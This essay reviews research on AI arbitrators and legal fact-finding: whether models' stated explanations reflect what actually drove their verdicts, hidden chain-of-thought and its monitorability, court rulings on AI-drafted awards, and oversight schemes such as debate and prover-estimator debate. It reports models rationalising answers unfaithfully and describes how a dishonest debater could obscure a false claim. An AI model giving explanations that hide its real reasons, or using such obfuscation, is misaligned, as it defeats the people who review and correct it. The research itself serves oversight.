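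In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) gave seven open models the same legal cases under two different legal authorities, keeping the facts the same. In one case, prison staff read a detainee's medical letters without consent, and the models were asked whether this violated the right to private life or, in the other version, the ban on torture. The models named the correct authority in 67–100% of their answers. But switching the authority changed the verdict in only 30–77% of the human-rights and US Supreme Court cases, depending on the model and the set of cases.

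Even that effect is partly noise. Rewording the question without changing its meaning altered 14–23% of the verdicts in one set of human-rights cases. A removal test on the warehouse case therefore also needs several runs of the full case in different words, to measure how much the answer varies with wording alone.

An unchanged verdict may also be right, since the same facts can violate both rules or neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore looked separately at cases where the correct answers differ. On a set of contract questions, the models changed their answers in 50–67% of such cases. This doesn't show that they ignored the clause they named. A model that ignored it completely would never have changed its answer, and ordinary errors could account for much of the result. The models' accuracy on the contract questions as a whole was 58–77%, and a model that answered each question correctly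 70% of the time, with independent mistakes, would change its answer in 0.7² + 0.3², or 58%, of the cases where the correct answers differ.

Luo and colleagues use removal to make the answer depend on what the explanation credits. A second model deletes everything in the question that the explanation doesn't credit. The first model then answers the shortened question in a new conversation, and only that answer counts. On the questions with hints, this raised the correlation between how much each part of the question influenced the answer and how often the explanation credited it from 0.27 to 0.87 for Qwen and from 0.34 to 0.92 for Gemma.

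The remedy makes sense when whatever the model left out is irrelevant, such as a nurse's sex, but it would be dangerous in fact-finding. If the draft award didn't mention the wiring complaint, the procedure would delete the complaint, the owner's probability would rise to 0.60, and the insurer would win because of an oversight. An arbitral institution should use the deletion as a test instead. If deleting the unmentioned evidence changes the answer, the explanation was incomplete and someone needs to review the case.

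### Predicting the model's other answers

The evidence most favourable to models' explanations comes from testing whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. For example, if an AI arbitrator says it rejected wiring as the cause of a fire because the warehouse held nothing flammable, the observer should expect it to reconsider if the inventory listed solvents.

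Mayne and colleagues applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Most of the questions asked for a yes-or-no judgment about a person from a short list of facts, such as whether a patient has heart disease. The observer was another language model. It saw the first model's answer to one question and predicted its answer to another that differed in at most two facts, once without the explanation and once with it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

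normalized gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observer is right 80% of the time without the explanation and 86% with it, the gain is 0.06/0.20, or 30%. Across 7,000 pairs of questions and five observers, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%, depending on the model, and accuracy rose by about 4 to 11 percentage points. No model could have reached a gain of 100%, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. Qwen3-32B had a gain of 36%, against an estimated ceiling of 78%.

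The explanations also led all five observers to the wrong prediction in 5–15% of cases. The rate was highest for the smallest models and about 6–9% for the larger commercial ones. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it swerved.

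Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations produced gains of 30–36%, depending on the model family, and the substitutes produced gains of 28–33%. The researchers take the difference of 2 to 4 points as evidence that a model's explanations contain information about itself that other models can't supply. That seems right, but explanations from a model with no access to the original model's reasoning still produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain. Most of an explanation's predictive value may therefore come from describing a sensible way to reach the answer, rather than from reporting how the model reached it.

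Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that both people and observer models predicted a model's answers to altered questions more accurately when they had its explanation. The weaker of the two observer models gained about twice as much as the stronger. Explanations written after the answer helped the observer models about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it.

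A second study by the same researchers, *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), contradicts that result. When three small models answered questions about a passage, reasoning written before answering improved the observer's accuracy by 18 to 24 points, while explanations written afterwards improved it by only 3 to 4. The tasks and models differed between the studies, so it isn't clear which result would hold for a draft award. The second study also found that making an explanation more fluent added little or nothing to its predictive value, which is a good reason not to judge an award's reasoning by how well it reads.

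These results are compatible with the cue studies. Luo and colleagues applied Mayne's measure to questions they had selected because a hint changed the answer. Predictions were worse with the explanations than without them, with gains of −8% for Qwen and −19% for Gemma. Explanations seem to be informative in ordinary cases and misleading when something improper influenced the answer. A losing party most needs the truth in those improperly influenced cases, which are hard to see in an average over thousands of ordinary questions. The average gain in Mayne's study also varied widely by subject, from 6% on moral dilemmas to 43% on diabetes. Nobody has measured the gain on disputes with conflicting testimony.

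### Reasoning that the user never sees

Users of many commercial models can't read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, so they can't compare it with the explanation the model gives. Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, gave GPT-5.4 recent freedom-of-expression cases from the European Court of Human Rights. On average it used between 1,700 and 3,600 tokens (words or parts of words) per case on internal reasoning, more than in the assessment it delivered. OpenAI charges for these tokens but doesn't release them. It may return a short summary, which was empty in 7–50% of cases, depending on the prompt.

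The visible assessments nearly always went through the four steps of the legal test. Yet in the 22 cases that law students rated, the model's predictions were no more accurate than always predicting a violation, except for one extra correct answer under one of the three prompts. The students gave almost the same average rating to the reasoning behind right predictions (4.27 out of 5) as to the reasoning behind wrong ones (4.20). In a case about photocopies sent to a Turkish prisoner, the model wrote that the facts strongly supported finding the state's interference unlawful. That would have been enough for a violation, but the model went on to the remaining steps without drawing the conclusion. This pattern would be expected if the model used the legal test to present its answer rather than to reach it. The pattern doesn't prove this, because a model can also reach its answer by applying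 the test badly. Raina and colleagues conclude only that a fluent assessment does not guarantee that its stated reasons produced the decision.

Developers can read the hidden reasoning, and some of them publish tests of it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, audited what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed up to mid-October 2026. They describe three ways in which written reasoning can be unfaithful, each of which needs its own test:

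- The model settles on an answer and then writes a justification. Planted cues can expose this.
- The model needs the extra computation that writing makes possible, but the words don't describe that computation. Testers can alter or cut the reasoning and see whether the answer suffers as it should.
- The exact wording carries hidden information. Testers can paraphrase the reasoning, and a drop in performance suggests that the wording was doing work no reader could see.

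None of the three companies reports a full set of such tests. Anthropic publishes scores for unfaithful reasoning, which have been improving in its more powerful models. OpenAI publishes evaluations, and those for GPT-6 Astra suggested that its reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. OpenAI also said that Astra can do many more tasks without writing any reasoning and has much more control over what it writes. Both abilities make the reasoning a less dependable record, though they don't make it false. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness in research papers but doesn't report it systematically in its safety reports. Buyers can't compare the companies' scores because the companies use different methods.

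These disclosures are mainly meant to show whether a monitor could catch a model planning something harmful. They cover the reasoning before the answer, but a model could reason faithfully there and still give different reasons in the award. An arbitral institution would therefore have to test its own system. It wouldn't need to see any hidden reasoning, only to submit the same case again without the accelerant traces.

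## How people can check an AI's findings under each norm

Most people who review an AI's findings have a draft, the evidence and limited time. They can't resubmit the case to the AI with an exhibit removed, so the errors they catch depend partly on what the draft includes.

Under legal probabilism, the draft can include a ledger with the prior of each account, the probability or likelihood ratio for each piece of evidence, and the posteriors. Under relative plausibility, it can include a table of the rival accounts, with the evidence that each one explains, the evidence it leaves out and the assumptions it needs. The two records expose different errors:

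| Error in the draft | Ledger | Table of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Slip in the arithmetic | Exposed, since anyone can redo the sum | Can't occur |
| Two connected witnesses counted as independent | Exposed, as two separate ratios | Hidden |
| Too much weight on one exhibit | Exposed | Hidden |
| Unchecked assumption | Hidden inside a number | Exposed, if the table lists it |
| Missing exhibit | Visible only by comparison with the file | Visible only by comparison with the file |
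| Missing account | Hidden | Hidden |

In the warehouse case, the ledger lists a probability of 0.1 for accelerant traces under the wiring account, because the warehouse might have stored something flammable. Suppose the right figure is 0.4 if the inventory lists solvents and 0.01 if it lists only bricks. The owner's posterior then falls to 0.24 with solvents or rises to 0.66 with bricks, and at 0.66 the insurer wins. A reviewer who sees only "0.1" has no particular reason to ask for the inventory, but one who reads in the table of accounts that the wiring account needs flammable goods has an obvious thing to check.

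The table has the opposite weakness. In the earlier example of two neighbours, one of whom only repeats the other's story, the table would record that the insurer's account explains both statements, whereas a ledger would show two likelihood ratios of 4, and the reviewer could ask whether the second adds anything. The table also doesn't show how much each entry counted, so a reviewer can't tell from it whether the insurer's account would still be the better explanation without the phone data.

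A missing explanation is the hardest error to notice because no document in the file corresponds to it. If the draft leaves out the explanation involving the stranger, the probabilities of the other two still add up to 1. Designers could get most of the benefits of both kinds of record by requiring a table of probabilities with a sentence justifying each number and a row for "something else".

### Rulings on delegation to AI

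Courts have begun to say what they expect of the person who signs. In *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's August 2025 award in a contract dispute between care residences and a public health body. The arbitrator had upheld a contractual deadline, and the court found that all the authorities behind his own reasoning were "hallucinated". Barry Sookman (2026), a Canadian lawyer, published the judgment's main passages in translation. According to Wolters Kluwer's *ARIHQ v Santé Québec*, an article on the case, no state court seems to have previously annulled an award written by AI.

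The public body objected that no expert had proved that AI was used. The judge, Martin Sheehan, replied that the civil standard of proof is the balance of probabilities. He inferred from the false authorities that the arbitrator had delegated his power to decide and had failed to review the result.

The false authorities are very strong evidence that the arbitrator didn't check the text. They are weaker evidence that software decided who won, since he could have made up his mind first and then asked a model for support. Sheehan's judgment cites an earlier Quebec ruling that decision-makers often discover a first impression was wrong when they try to write reasons for it. An arbitrator who lets software write the reasons gives up that check even if he chose the winner himself. The human arbitrator in the American Arbitration Association's process may give it up too, because the AI writes the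 first draft.

Sheehan allowed that an award might survive if the use of AI was minimal or concerned a less important issue. The Supreme Court of India was stricter in July 2026, holding that a decision must be set aside if even "an iota" of hallucinated material entered it, whether or not it affected the result. That rule is easier to apply, but it treats a harmless false footnote the same as an invented basis for the whole decision.

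Justice Ingrid Opperman quoted the Indian ruling later that month in the High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026). A father wanted to move two children to a cheaper school, and an acting judge had ordered that they stay where they were while he appealed. The acting judge's reasons contained about a dozen false or muddled references, including a case that doesn't exist. Opperman thought AI was the most plausible explanation for the invented case, but she did not treat that explanation as a finding of fact, because the acting judge had not yet had a chance to respond.

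Opperman said that if she had been able to conclude that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his dispute. She accepted AI as an aid to research, summarising and drafting if the judge verifies the output. She reconsidered the case using real authorities and reached the same result as the acting judge. The other two judges agreed on the result but declined to discuss AI, so her remarks about it are not the court's ruling.

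Parties to an arbitration can agree to more than parties in court can. Milo (2026), in *The Honourable Mr Justice Claude*, recalls a South African arbitration in which he, as the arbitrator's assistant, wrote the first draft of the award. The losing side challenged the award and failed, since the parties had agreed to his help. The appeal court said the question was "whether the arbitrator exercised his own judgment in deciding the issues". Milo thinks informed consent can similarly allow a larger role for AI.

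In both of the 2026 cases, false legal authorities revealed the problem. Law360 asks how anyone could detect overreliance on AI without such obvious signs. Detection is especially difficult for findings of fact, because a draft can cite only real exhibits and still draw the wrong conclusion from them. Opperman wrote that law must be verifiable, so that others can "find it and check it". A ledger or a table of accounts would let people check findings of fact in a similar way, and researchers have been testing procedures that could make such checks more reliable.

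### Debate between models

Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed AI debate in 2018. Two models argue for opposite answers before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model. The hope is that a judge who couldn't find the flaw in an argument can still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

The best-known early debate experiment, by Akbir Khan and colleagues in 2024, used questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Human judges got 88% of the questions right and model judges 76%, compared with 60% and 48% without a debate. That year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped most clearly when the debaters had information the judge lacked, with mixed results on other tasks. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes the experiments from this period as some evidence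 that debate helps certain limited model judges.

An arbitrator has all the exhibits, so the clearest benefit in those experiments may not apply to arbitration unless the file is too long to read properly.

More recent results depend on who is judging. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) report the contrast stated in their title, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit for weak model judges when their verdicts are used to reward stronger models. Both findings can be right, because a judge may reach better verdicts after hearing two sides and still fail to correct a view it has already formed. The first result is more encouraging for an arbitral institution, because its final judge is a person.

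Researchers also use "debate" for a discussion in which several copies of a model answer a question, read one another's answers and revise their own. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reviews the controlled comparisons. In one, a simple majority vote over the first answers accounted for most of the gain. Others found that models switched from correct answers to a wrong consensus. An institution that wants a second opinion from a model should therefore get it before showing the model the first.

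### Assigning probabilities to an opponent's claims

Ordinary debate has a loophole called the *obfuscated arguments problem*. A dishonest debater can split a false claim into many parts so that one part must be wrong but nobody can find which. For example, a debater might claim that a huge number is prime, divide all the smaller numbers into ranges, and claim that no range contains a factor. A quick test can prove that the number isn't prime without revealing a factor, so the honest opponent knows that the argument is wrong but can't say which range contains a factor. An insurer with thousands of pages of phone and bank records could build a similar argument against a warehouse owner.

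Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, try to close the loophole by no longer requiring the opponent to find the flaw. Simplified a little, their procedure works like this:

1. One model, the prover, says whether a claim is true. The other, the estimator, gives the claim a probability.
2. The prover splits the claim into a few subclaims that together would settle it.
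3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the original claim was too high, too low or about right. It earns a reward if it correctly predicts how that figure differs from what the probabilities of the subclaims imply.
5. The prover picks one subclaim, and the process repeats until the question is small enough for a person to judge directly. That judgment settles the last reward.

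Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can give each subclaim a probability of 0.9. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1 and the prover gains little. If the prover repeats the tactic on that subclaim, the error in the next round is about 0.01.

An honest prover can lose too if its argument is fragile. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this with a number ρ. If each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion must change with a probability of at most

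ρ × ε.

An argument that needs all ten of its subclaims to be true has a ρ of 10. With a 2% chance of error in each, the conclusion could be wrong up to 20% of the time. If the conclusion needs only more than half of ten true subclaims to hold up, ρ is 2 and the limit is 4%. The procedure favours an honest prover that has an argument with a low ρ and knows the answers to the subclaims. The prover's guaranteed reward shrinks as ρ grows. An estimator with somewhat more computing power than the prover can hold a dishonest prover's average reward down even if the argument is fragile. (A version from July 2026 corrected an error in the original definition of fragility.)

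Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect legal arguments to have a low ρ because they combine many uncertain pieces of evidence. This is reasonable when five witnesses saw the same thing, but less convincing when a claim has several elements, since failing to prove any one of them defeats the whole claim. A court may still accept a procedure that rejects some true but fragile arguments, because the burden of proof has the same effect.

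The procedure combines the two norms by having one side build an explanation and the other assign consistent probabilities to its parts. Two obstacles make it hard to use in an arbitration. The estimator's work grows exponentially with the number of subclaims in each round, so each claim must be split into only a few. The proof also assumes that the final human judgment is correct, but a person who can look up whether an inventory lists solvents may be unable to tell whether a neighbour is lying. The paper's results are theorems, so experiments would be needed to find out whether real models behave as the proofs require.

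### The Tribunal experiment

Pavlíček's own experiment, published in November 2026, tested a procedure that a person can inspect more easily. Pavlíček and colleagues gave models 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated, each with a packet that mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with passages written for other claims. The possible verdicts were supported, refuted, not enough information and conflicting evidence.

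A "Tribunal" reached its verdict in four steps:

1. Two models, an advocate and a challenger, separately proposed findings for or against the claim, each with a quotation.
2. Software checked that the quotations appeared in the passages.
3. An auditor model read each quotation without knowing which way the proposer thought it pointed.
4. Software admitted a finding if the auditor agreed with the proposer and no other rule blocked it. It then derived the verdict, or abstained if it had admitted nothing.

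The researchers call a decided verdict with its quotations a *certificate*. They also tried letting certificates replace the verdicts of a single model judge. The small judge had nine billion parameters and the larger one 27 billion:

| Procedure | Correct, of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| Small judge | 186 | 3,754 |
| Larger judge from the same family | 156 | 3,824 |
| Small judge, vote of five | 196 | 18,678 |
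| Small judge, corrected by certificates | 195 | about 21,000 |
| Tribunal alone, six versions | 153–164 | 16,510–17,876 |

The vote and the certificates each improved the small judge by about three percentage points, at a similar cost. Neither gain is large. Reordering the passages alone changed whether the answer was right on 8% of the claims, and the margin of error for the certificates' gain includes zero. The certificates corrected 16 of the small judge's mistakes but overturned seven of its correct verdicts.

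The Tribunal alone did badly because it abstained on almost half of the claims. With the small model in every role, it abstained on 132 claims, and the single judge was right on 63 of those. When the Tribunal decided, it was right 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge.

The larger judge also found the evidence insufficient more often. One claim named two men who had thrown bacon at a mosque and been jailed for eight months. The evidence described the attack and the sentence but didn't name the men. The small judge, like the fact-checkers, counted this as support, but the larger one answered that there was not enough information. That answer isn't obviously a mistake, since the instructions called for evidence of the whole claim. The researchers had developed those instructions with the small model, compressed all the models and turned off their reasoning, so the experiment doesn't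 show that larger models are generally worse at checking facts.

Two Tribunals with the same auditor reached the same outcome on 85–95% of the claims, even when different models proposed the findings, so the procedure works much like a second judge despite having several roles. Using an auditor from another company didn't make the certificates more reliable. The larger judge and a Google model gave the same wrong verdict on 115 of the 124 claims they both got wrong, so an institution designing a review process can't assume that a model from a different developer will catch the first model's mistakes.

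The certificates are meant to give a person something to check, but the results of one test are discouraging. The researchers removed the real evidence and left only passages written for other claims. The Tribunal with the small model should have abstained, but it still issued 38 certificates. One refuted the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals by quoting a passage about a prank website called React 365, whose only connection to the claim was the number. The quotation was genuine, and the auditor had approved it. A person would see the problem at once, but only by reading the passage as well as the certificate.

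Strict rules caused the opposite problem. Three pieces of evidence put tourism at 8% to 11% of Kenya's economy, which refuted a claim of 24%. When the larger model filled every role, both proposers and the auditor agreed, but a rule blocked the finding because the claim didn't state a year, so the Tribunal abstained.

Pavlíček and colleagues review earlier studies in which readers who saw a convincing but wrong explanation did worse than readers who saw nothing, and showing readers the retrieved passages was safer. An arbitrator should therefore probably read the key exhibits before the AI's analysis of them.

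The Tribunal follows neither norm. It records which evidence supports or contradicts a claim, but it doesn't weigh the evidence or compare rival accounts. Most legal disputes have real evidence on both sides, as the warehouse case does. The Tribunal is designed to answer "conflicting" when the evidence is like this, and it did so in only two of its 958 certificates. An AI arbitrator could use the quotation check and the auditor to establish what each exhibit shows, but it would still need one of the norms to reach a finding.

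### Separating the calculation from the explanation

Another approach is to do the reasoning in ordinary software and use the language model only to explain it. In *An exploratory study of hybrid explanation of Bayesian network derived likelihood ratios*, Keppens uses a Bayesian network to calculate the strength of a piece of evidence and GPT-5.4 to put the result into words.

In one of the examples, a trace on the victim of a violent crime matches a suspect. The network needs these probabilities:

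| | Suspect guilty | Suspect innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect had contact with the victim | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| Contact left a trace | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Evidence matches although the suspect left no trace | 0.02 | 0.02 |

A match then has a probability of about 0.814 if the suspect is guilty and 0.022 if not, so the likelihood ratio is about 37. A judge can't tell from that figure alone which input to question. Halving the chance of a coincidental match raises the ratio to 68, while doubling the chance that innocent contact leaves a trace lowers it only to 34. With a good explanation, the judge would therefore know to question the chance of a coincidental match.

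Keppens compares three designs. In the first, GPT-5.4 receives the network and must do the calculation itself. In the second, it also receives the likelihood ratio and the probability of each variable under both hypotheses. The third adds a partial record of how information flows through the network, so the model can explain which paths matter. The instructions require the model to use only what is in the prompt or what follows from it.

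Keppens warns that a model writes its explanation after the fact and may not describe how it actually reasoned. That matters less here because the explanation is about the network. A reviewer can test the claim that coincidental matches matter most by changing that input and seeing how the result changes. Reasoning models with access to code may not need the network for the arithmetic, but the network gives the parties inputs they can inspect and challenge. The parties could still overlook flaws in the network's structure, and a fluent explanation might make them less likely to question it.

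*ABDA-NL* (Bowers, Caminada and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar design for arguments without probabilities. Software decides which arguments survive the objections against them, while a language model translates between English and the software's formal rules and answers questions about the case. The main example is *Popov v. Hayashi*, an American case about who owned a baseball. Under one rule, if Popov testified that he had full control of the ball, then normally he did. Another rule blocks that inference if his testimony was inconsistent. The whole case has 38 rules, which produce 77 arguments and 24 attacks between arguments.

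The tool marks each conclusion as accepted, rejected or undecided, and can show the exchange of objections that led to that status. A user can suspend an assumption and see which conclusions would change before applying the edit. In the warehouse case, a reviewer could suspend the assumption that the building held solvents and see whether the tool still accepted the wiring account. The software also checks every quotation in the model's answers against the documents, and rules the model proposes take effect only after the user approves them.

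This gives people who distrust numbers something close to an itemized record they can check. But the tool only partly implements relative plausibility, because it compares conflicting arguments by their weakest links, using strength levels that someone has to assign, rather than by how much of the evidence each account explains. It also can't introduce the stranger if the rules omit him.

### Legal doctrine and checklists

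A court could also try to constrain the language model itself by requiring it to justify its decisions in terms of legal doctrine, the settled concepts and tests of a field of law, as human judges must. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) tested whether this helps. They start from the view that a human judge who supervises an AI clerk "can only do so much".

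Seven models, counting two settings of GPT-5 separately, predicted how the European Court of Human Rights would decide real cases on freedom of assembly and what reasons it would give. In the simplest version of the experiment, they received only the case. In the second, they also received an outline of the court's four-stage test, which asks whether the right applies, whether the state interfered with it, whether the interference was justified, and what follows. In the other four, they received relevant doctrine retrieved from passages in the court's guide, from a structured map of its concepts, or from both, combined in one of two ways.

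The best models did well even without help, and retrieving doctrine brought both their predictions and their reasons significantly closer to the court's. But there were only 13 test cases, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training. Engel and colleagues argue that memory alone wouldn't explain why adding doctrine improved the results.

It is harder to tell whether doctrine constrained the models or only gave them better words for a conclusion they would have reached anyway, a possibility the researchers raise. The models' better predictions are some evidence that doctrine affected their decisions. Their better reasons are weaker evidence, because Tapwal and colleagues found that a list of criteria could make models' explanations echo irrelevant cues more often. The experiment with doctrine also concerned legal reasoning. Courts have far less doctrine on how to combine conflicting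 evidence, so a model would have less to retrieve for a factual question such as who started a fire.

Hampson's checklist for judges could fill part of that gap, because it follows the stages of weighing evidence. It is meant for judges examining their own reasoning or an expert's report, but an arbitrator could also use it on an AI's draft. For example, if a draft considers only the owner and the wiring as explanations, a question about *false dichotomies* should prompt the reviewer to ask about a stranger. *Link-skipping* means passing over a step in a chain of inferences. The phone data show only where the phone was, so the reviewer still has to ask whether the owner was carrying it and, if so, whether the owner went into the building or was just nearby.

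The checklist also covers *convergence neglect*, which is failing to see how strongly independent pieces of evidence support each other. Reviewers who look only for weaknesses may make this mistake, because they can find an innocent explanation for each exhibit and miss how unlikely it is that all the explanations are true.

Researchers could test the checklist by giving arbitrators draft awards with planted errors, such as a missing account or a witness counted twice, and comparing how many errors they find with and without it. Giving some arbitrators a ledger and others a table of accounts would also show which record helps people catch more errors.
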